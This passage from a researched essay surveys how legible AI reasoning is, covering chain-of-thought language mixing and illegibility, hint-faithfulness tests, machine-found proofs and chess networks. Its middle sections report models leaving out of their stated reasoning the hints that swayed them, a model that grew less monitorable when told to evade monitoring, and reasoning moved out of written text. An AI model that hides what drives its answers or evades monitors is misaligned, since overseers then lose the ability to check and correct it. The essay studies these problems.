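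For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the working that were in the desired language. If that language was English and 900 of 1,000 words were English, the reward would be 0.9. To test the effect, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model with and without the extra reward. The model mixed languages more as training went on unless it had the reward, which kept the language consistent. Maths results were about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse.

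DeepSeek measured only a small loss in performance, but it did so on a model with 7 billion parameters, and R1-Zero has 671 billion. Comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1 doesn't help much, because DeepSeek changed much else in the training as well. R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8 percent) and clearly worse on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8 against 88.1 percent).

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that R1 still mixed languages, and that restricting models' written reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters significantly improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

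Language mixing is a mild problem for a reviewer, because someone who reads both languages can follow the text. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people switch languages too. DeepSeek's reward checks only which language the words belong to, so nonsensical English would still get a full score.

### Working that makes no sense

Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is about text that seems meaningless in any language. Jose collected three answers from R1 to each of 100 graduate-level science questions and had another model, GPT-4o, score how illegible the working was. A participant in the online discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for the Chinese model QwQ, and about 3.3 for smaller models trained on R1's output.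 According to Sullivan and Koller, accuracy fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts, which suggests that the models were using them.

The result for R1 has not held up. Because anyone can download R1, many companies run copies of it and sell access. Jose's run sent all its requests to one of these companies. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment through a different company and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

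| | Jose's run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Working scored 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the questions where the original working was least legible, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent in the repeat. The first company had probably set up its copy badly, and that caused much of the gibberish. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that GPT-4o had sometimes given high scores to working that was legible but hard to follow. The repeat covered only R1, so the scores for R1-Zero and QwQ have not been checked in this way.

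Jose still thinks that models may get some use out of illegible text. It could be better than no working but worse than clear working. Removing the strange passages compares them with no working, while the repeat compares them with clear working, so the two results don't contradict each other. The first comparison matters more to a reviewer, because she can't check the reasoning behind an answer that depends on passages she can't read.

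A model's working can also be hard to use if it skips steps, even when every sentence is plain. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models the opening parts of 84,000 pieces of working from twelve models and had them finish the problems. The working of more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a capable model can still show its steps.

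### Shorthand, leftovers or faults

People who study strange working disagree about where it comes from. One explanation is that it is a useful private shorthand. Developers often penalise long working to save computing costs, which encourages a model to pack more into fewer words, as people do in notes to themselves. If this explanation is right, a reader might be able to learn the shorthand.

Some of the best-known examples of strange chain of thought don't look like shorthand. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and repeating a word saves no space. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* describes a small experiment that also counts against the shorthand explanation, though its author still finds that explanation plausible.

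The strange text could also be left over from training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that training can strengthen phrases that happened to appear before rewarded answers, even if they didn't contribute to those answers. If a phrase appears by chance in several good answers early on, the model may keep writing it.

Something may also have gone wrong, as it apparently did with the copy of R1 that Jose used. Developers can also pass on odd habits by training a new model on an older one's reasoning. One participant in *The unintelligibility is ours* blames o3's repeated words almost entirely on safety training that came after its main training, but says that ordinary words had already taken on new meanings before then. Others reply that o3 is far stranger than other companies' models and may be a poor guide to what training normally produces.

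Sullivan and Koller tested how training affects the readability of a model's working. They trained three small models on school maths problems, both by having them imitate written solutions and, separately, by rewarding correct answers. Other models then read part of the working, without the question, and guessed the answer it would lead to. For two of the three models, the guesses were worse when the training had rewarded correct answers. The third could already solve many of the problems before training, and its working was about equally readable either way.

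For the two models whose working got harder to read, copies trained on rewards, each from a different random starting point, were also worse at reading each other's working than copies trained on written solutions were, so if the reward-trained copies had developed a private shorthand, each had its own.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this kind of drift limits how well a model can perform, but the proof is weaker evidence about readability than it seems, because it counts any departure from how people write *and answer* as drift. A model that showed its working in flawless English would still drift if it were right more often than people are. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the working stays like people's mistaken reasoning while the answers improve, the words must have changed their meaning. But a model could also use plain words to write correct reasoning that people rarely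 think of.

More than one explanation may be right, even for the same model. A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that a model might first produce gibberish that does nothing, then start to use it where plain words would also work, and finally depend on it. A tester could check by deleting a strange passage and having the model continue. If accuracy stays the same over many problems, the passage was probably a leftover. If accuracy falls, the tester can replace the passage with a plain translation. If the translation restores accuracy, the passage was shorthand that people can learn. If no translation works, people can't yet follow that part of the reasoning.

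### Hints that the working leaves out

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), however, describes 25 percent as the low end for some types of hint, not as an average. When the researchers trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

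Young ran a similar test on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used two methods to judge whether their working acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the working depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

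| Model | Hint acknowledged, judged by Claude | Hint acknowledged, phrase search first | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
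| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |

The rates are mostly much higher than Anthropic's, but they depend heavily on the method. R1's rate rose from 39 percent to 74.8 percent, and Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company running R1 may have updated it, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Qwen3.5-27B's rate is nearly perfect by one method and mediocre by the other. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the rule for counting a mention. Model size made little difference.

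How often the model's working acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A reviewer who sees a model mention a stolen answer key shouldn't assume that it will also mention pressure to agree with someone.

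In a rough keyword count, the working mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of cases, but the final answer did in only 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Reviewers often can't see the full working because, as Roytburg and colleagues note, the companies behind the leading closed models provide only summaries of it.

The test has weaknesses. Young asked each question once with each hint and once without, so a model that wavered between answers could have chosen the hinted one by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) also objects that working can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at answer C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then determine the answer. The working would be incomplete but not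 false. This defence is reasonable, but a reviewer who wants to know everything a plan depends on still needs to be told about the professor's opinion.

Researchers can change a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes, instead of relying on what the model mentions. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious inserted mistake, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks, so a model that passes this test on arithmetic may fail it on law.

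### A newer model that is harder to monitor

A model's working can still be useful when it is unfaithful. A safety team may only need it to contain enough signs of trouble for a person or another program to notice, a property called *monitorability*. Researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere argued in 2025 that such monitoring was valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

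It has since become weaker in at least one leading model. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, OpenAI takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on reading the chain of thought.

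A model could also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's design, which repeatedly passes information through parts of the network. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the approach further, until people could not see a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

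### Changing the case to test an explanation

A reviewer can test an explanation without looking inside the model, by changing the case and checking whether the stated reason predicts the new answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses a setting well suited to this test, where training might reward a model for approving loans to Canadians and refusing them to Americans.

Suppose that such a model approves a Canadian with an income of $60,000 who wants to borrow $20,000. It writes that it approves loans when the applicant's income is at least twice the loan. The reviewer changes one detail at a time, then both, and writes down what the rule predicts before running the model. The results here are made up:

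| Nationality | Income | Loan | Stated rule predicts | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | $60,000 | $20,000 | Approve | Approve |
| Canadian | $24,000 | $20,000 | Approve only if income is at least $40,000, so refuse | Approve |
| American | $60,000 | $20,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| American | $24,000 | $20,000 | Refuse | Refuse |

The stated rule predicts two of the four answers correctly, and nationality predicts all four. Only the two middle cases distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answer in the others. A reviewer who tested only rich Canadians and poor Americans would have found that the stated rule fit every answer. She should think of rival explanations first, then choose cases where their predictions differ from the stated rule's.

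Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she should run each case several times. If the model approves the low-income Canadian nine times out of ten, the stated rule is wrong about that case. If it approves five times out of ten, income may be one influence among several. She also has to check every answer against the original explanation, because a model that writes a new reason for each answer can make them all look sensible without having predicted any of them.

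If the explanation is longer, a second person should read it and predict the model's answers without having seen any of them. A third person should predict the same answers without the explanation, since anyone can guess that a bank will probably lend to a rich applicant who asks for a small loan. If the second person gets 72 of 100 cases right and the third gets 70, the explanation has added almost nothing.

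An explanation can pass this test even if the model didn't use it to reach its answers. If nearly all the Canadians in the test cases were rich and nearly all the Americans were poor, the income rule would predict the answers very well, and a reviewer could rely on it for similar applicants. But it would fail for a poor Canadian.

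## Sorting machine-found proofs, programs and designs

People can study a proof, a computer program or a circuit without an explanation from the system that produced it. Most of the results below also come with a good check that they work. They differ in how much effort people needed to follow them, and nobody has yet managed to follow some of them.

### Programs short enough to read

In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaDev, a descendant of AlphaZero that builds programs one processor instruction at a time. It searched for routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Larger sorting programs call these routines constantly. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human-written version. One step of the older routine finds the smallest of three numbers A, B and C, although an earlier step has already made sure that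 B is no larger than C. The smaller of A and B must therefore be the smallest of the three, so AlphaDev's routine can ignore C. The researchers explained this themselves, and a programmer can follow it quickly. The routine only compares and moves numbers, so running it on the 13 possible orderings of three numbers (counting ties) checks it completely.

The results of FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the same year, were harder to interpret. One of its problems was to find large *cap sets*, which are sets of points with no three on a line. Each point has *n* coordinates, and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A language model writes a short program that gives every point a priority, and a fixed routine adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would form a line with two already in the set. The programs that produce the largest sets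 go back to the model as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496.

The researchers also read the programs, and in one for a related construction in 12 dimensions, they noticed that the coordinates fell into four groups of three and that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search could handle up to 24 dimensions, and the best proven growth rate of cap sets rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202 per extra dimension. People had taken an idea from a machine's program and used it on new cases, but the symmetry still doesn't explain why these sets are so large.

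Matrix multiplication has been harder to explain. The school method multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with eight multiplications of numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method also works on 4 by 4 matrices if each is divided into four 2 by 2 blocks. Using it once on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for better schemes into a one-player game for AlphaTensor, another descendant of AlphaZero. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the task. Each move subtracts the contribution of one multiplication, and the goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which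 language models repeatedly rewrite programs, found a scheme with 48 multiplications that also works for complex numbers.

Anyone patient enough can check such a scheme by multiplying out the brackets and comparing the 16 entries of the answer, but this doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough. Specialists have still been able to improve and adapt these schemes. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer used their own computer search to lower another of AlphaTensor's records, for 5 by 5 matrices, from 96 multiplications to 95. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used known symmetries of the problem to turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that needs no complex numbers. But no short explanation of the number 48 seems to have appeared, so people have followed these schemes only in part.

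### Detectors and chips

Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used a program to design gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to measure tiny changes in distance. The program starts with a large arrangement of mirrors, lasers and other parts, and adjusts their properties to improve the detector's simulated sensitivity. If a mirror ends up letting all the light through, the researchers can remove it. They published 50 designs that did better in simulation than the human designs used for comparison.

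According to the science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy, Adhikari at first found the program's output incomprehensible, a mess with no sense of symmetry. One design had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the sensor. The team needed months to recognise that the ring reduced quantum noise by a principle already in the literature, which Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

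Nobody has reported a similar success with the wireless chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described in 2024. Engineers usually use coils, straight lines and other standard shapes for the metal parts that guide radio signals, partly because they know how these shapes behave. The Princeton method divides the area into small squares, each of which is either metal or empty. A neural network predicts how a pattern will pass signals at different frequencies, and a search looks for good patterns. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows about 10^77 patterns. The resulting designs look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them.

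His remark is an impression from someone who knows the designs well. He doesn't describe a long, failed attempt to explain one, like the months the detector team spent on the ring. The group built and measured some of the chips, which is good evidence that they work at the frequencies and in the conditions tested. The group also found that people sometimes had to correct the program's layouts.

### Nine mathematicians rewrite a proof

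The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies often test their models on them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of problems, had missed.

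On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. A point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 12 others at distance 5: four along its row and column, and eight that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1. Some larger distances occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than *n*. If that number is written as a power of *n*, though, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős believed this was true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

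*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians. It starts from the fact that each point of Erdős's grid can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In many larger number systems, the whole numbers form a grid in more than two dimensions, which can be projected onto the plane. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one of these systems and take more and more of its points. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that this gives the same result as Erdős's grid whichever system one chooses, so a person who tried it would see no reason to go on. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and changed the number system, letting the number of dimensions grow.

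Suppose that *f* dimensions give at most *B*^*f* points and at least *A*^*f* pairs at unit distance, counting each pair twice. If *A* is larger than *B* and both stay fixed as *f* grows, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log *A* ÷ log *B*. If *A* is 110 and *B* is 100, this power is about 1.02. In Alon and colleagues' version, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture. The hard part is keeping *A* and *B* fixed. To do this, the model used an infinite sequence of number systems, called a *class field tower*, that mathematicians had known about for decades.

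The human version is simpler than the machine's. The model's proof had to control the behavior of many different prime numbers in the tower, and Sawin saw after reading it that one prime is enough. The model also used a type of tower that is slightly more awkward to write about, and Alon and colleagues found no clear reason for this in its chain of thought. Readers need one or two semesters of graduate number theory to follow the human version.

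Sawin also tried the idea on two related problems, one about the number of different distances between points and one about unit distances in three dimensions, and could identify what blocks it in each case. This resembles the test with new chess positions because he worked out where the method fails without the machine's help. The day after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians opened a public discussion about how large the exponent can be. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites this discussion among several follow-ups. People had not yet found the strategy, but specialists learned to use it within weeks.

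### How much of a hint experts would have needed

Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the counterexample: time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of class field towers. Few people had all four. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of dimensions grow, but such constructions are hard to reason about and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one.

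Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hint that experts would need to reconstruct it. If the hint is *k* bits long and the experts then need time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The first term allows for experts who find the hint by trying every possibility, which takes at most eight tries for a 3-bit hint and about a billion for a 30-bit one. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample", which is surprising but only one bit long. A later hint would be to try number systems with more and more dimensions while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole list of hints is fairly short, and that the proof of a related theorem by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would have needed a longer one, but he admits that this is speculation.

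It is also hard to establish that an idea is new. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a paper with proofs of ten more results. Scientific American reported that, according to experts who read it, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. Wood makes a similar complaint about the unit distance paper. A person who fails to cite a closely related idea has probably not seen it, but a language model may have learned it in training.

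### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of results. One of them concerns matrix multiplication, which AlphaTensor also worked on, but for very large matrices. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that it lowers the best known exponent, which describes how fast the work grows with the width of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, 7 with Strassen's, about 5.2 at the old exponent and about 4.8 at the new one. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

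Many of the proofs come with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported such code for 127 of the solved problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported it for about 42 percent of the main results, a figure that may reflect later additions or a different way of counting.

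Reviewers quickly found errors in the unchecked part. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one of the three invalidated the other two, which depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi. OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

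Even a checked proof can be very hard to read. One manuscript, which has a Lean certificate, proves the *unique games conjecture*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximate answer is hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, read the manuscript on the evening of its release. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her as saying that it felt like the work of someone on psychedelics, with much that was unclear and "lots of name dropping of previous work". He added that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. But this was one day after the release, and Adhikari's team needed months to understand a single ring of light.

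Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better, according to Infobae. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

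Two of the manuscripts allow a comparison between a raw text and an edited one. Both concern the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about exactly where a certain function linked to the prime numbers equals zero. Each proves a weaker statement that rules out zeros in part of the region where earlier methods allowed them, and one rules out a larger part than the other. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that people had edited the manuscript with the weaker of the two results to make it more readable. By 22 October the mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier techniques that manuscript uses, believed it was correct. The editing and his familiarity with the methods may both have helped him reach that view.

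A certificate may also belong to a different proof from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician could therefore understand every line of the paper and still not know why the checked proof works.

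### A missing idea, an intricate argument and too much to read

"I can't understand this" can mean several things. The reader may lack one idea, the argument may have too many connected parts to hold in mind, or there may simply be too much text. It may also be badly written. A reviewer can find out which by changing one thing at a time:

| Obstacle | What to try | Result that points to this obstacle |
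|---|---|---|
| An idea nobody had | Give experts a short hint | They reconstruct most of the argument |
| An intricate argument | Have experts study one part each | They follow their own parts but can't say what each contributes without describing many others |
| Too much to read | Add more readers | Each can report on a share, and short reports are enough to combine |
| Poor writing | Have someone rewrite a section | New readers find the rewritten section much easier |

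Unit distance is the clearest example of a missing idea. The October release is mainly a problem of volume, because 372 groups of mathematicians could each take one family of results and work separately. A single proof can have the same problem. The one about Pythagorean triples has billions of cases, all checked in the same way. More readers would help with volume but not with intricacy, because somebody still has to see how the parts fit together.

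The number of readers hasn't grown with the amount of text. Many of the October manuscripts run to more than 100 pages. Mathematicians are also using AI more in their own papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

Some evidence suggests that machine proofs also tend to be more tangled. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs by measuring the distance from each proof back to the earlier results it uses. The average distance was 111.2 for AI and 86.3 for people. The earlier results that only the AI used depended on one another in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 29.5 percent for those that only people used. A reader who meets one unfamiliar result in an AI proof will therefore often have to learn several. The paper suggests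 this may be why such proofs seem less intuitive, but these measurements don't show how well anyone understood the proofs.

The length of a computer-checked proof is a poor guide to whether people can follow it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of the unit distance proof with 14,831 lines, while an independent version has about 33,000. Both assume the same two earlier theorems without proving them. Alon and colleagues explain the argument in a few pages. The Lean versions are much longer because Lean requires many small steps that a mathematician would skip.

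This makes it hard to classify the largest case so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. But much of the code may be routine, and nobody yet knows how short a human version could be.

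Alpöge gave a hint in a letter that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method needs a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. Claude imitated it by applying one operation, called a *theta lift*, about √*X* times for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expects other people to simplify the proof massively. If experts can rebuild the argument from a few such hints, the main obstacle was a missing idea. If they can't, the argument may be intricate, or Alpöge may have left out the most important hints.

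*An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying of the same proof, "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". This is a fair description of what people had learned soon after the announcement, but it could change within months, as it did for the gravitational-wave detector.

Readers can also disagree about what a machine has proved, as a dispute over another long proof shows. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. A committee of physicists first held back the 1,147-page text, then released the Lean code and later the text. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. To settle this,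 an expert must read the statement of the theorem closely, which takes far less time than reading the proof. Within hours of the code's release, other groups had AI agents writing their own explanations of it. If these explanations are good, machines may do much of the explaining in future, but people will still have to test their own understanding of the result.

### Which results people hear about

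Most of the well-explained cases above are well known partly because somebody explained them. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, says that the proof was easier to check because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented readable programs as an advantage of FunSearch, so a program that revealed a symmetry was a natural example for them to show.

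Suppose, for illustration, that machines produce 100 correct results and people can easily explain 30 of them. If 90 percent of the explainable results and 30 percent of the others are published, readers see 27 explainable results and 21 others. About 56 percent of the results they see are explainable, compared with 30 percent of all the results.

Companies also choose which attempts to show. OpenAI described its August results as "a selection of ten", and Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve. For October, the company said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9 percent, but this isn't a success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved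 others. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

Machine checking has weakened the selection against proofs that people can't follow. A journal would normally reject a proof that no referee could follow, but mathematicians can now accept that a 17-million-line proof is correct before anyone understands it. The fame of the problem then matters more, because people will spend months studying a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not a proof of an obscure result. Results published in 2026 may therefore include more unexplained ones than in earlier years, even if machines produce the same mixture as before.

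A fairer estimate would use a list of problems that outsiders fix in advance and count every attempt. The *First Proof* challenge of February 2026 came close. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the challenge set ten research problems to which its authors already had solutions, and OpenAI ran a model on all ten and published its attempts. To measure how many machine proofs people can follow, researchers could pick correct ones at random from such a list and give each to specialists for the same number of hours. The specialists would then have to use the proof's idea on a related problem, as Sawin did. Nobody seems to have done this yet, so the successes described here show that people can follow some important machine results, but not what share.

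## Predicting which kind a training process will produce

The results people hear about are a selected sample, so they are a poor guide to what the next system will produce. Its training method may be a better guide. A trained network can store far less than a tablebase, which holds a separate answer for every position, and this affects what kind of strategy the network can hold.

### What moves from the search into the network

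During training, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and its successors gradually learn to propose immediately the moves that previously took a search to find.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with complete tablebases for nine endings with three or four pieces. It tested a weak network, trained for 60 updates from random play, and a strong one, the best available in May 2021. Each network chose a move in about 20.7 million positions where it was possible to make a mistake, meaning a move that threw away a win or a draw.

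| | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with a search of 400 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without a search than the weak one made with a search. So training had enabled the network to find directly much of what had previously required a search.

### Why a network has to learn patterns

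The tablebases for up to seven pieces cover about 5 × 10^14 positions. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and one of the larger chess networks that researchers have described has 270 million. Even the larger network has one parameter for every 1.9 million positions, or one bit for every 58,000 positions at 32 bits per parameter.

A network of this size can't store a separate answer for each position, so it has to rely on features that many positions share. In some positions, those features will point to the wrong move, and the program will make a mistake unless its search catches the error.

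Small size alone doesn't prove this, because a short program can print a whole tablebase given enough time. But a network does a fixed and fairly small amount of calculation for each position, so it can't work backward from checkmate for each move.

Leela's mistakes fit the argument. Haque and colleagues sorted positions by *decision depth*, which for a won position is the number of half-moves to mate. In queen against rook, the ending that Browne failed to win at his first attempt, the network on its own made mistakes more often at depths that few positions share. It also made mistakes in about 2 percent of the drawn positions, which are rare in this ending, but in only about 0.15 percent of the won ones. The network seems to have learned the common cases and missed the rare ones. But it may have missed them because they seldom came up in its training games, not because it lacked the capacity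 to learn them. Haque and colleagues had not yet counted how often the rare cases came up in training.

The search removed most of these mistakes, though some took much longer than others. In one position, the king could win by going to d3 or d5, but Leela first chose c3, which only draws. It took about 12,000 looks to switch to a winning move. In another, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 looks replaced it with a king move that draws. The program settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 looks. In cases like these, only a large set of variations justifies the right move, so a person would have to calculate them or memorise the exception.

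### Playing chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess using learned patterns alone. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They trained networks to predict the evaluation of a move directly from the position. To play, a network evaluates every legal move once and picks the one it rates highest.

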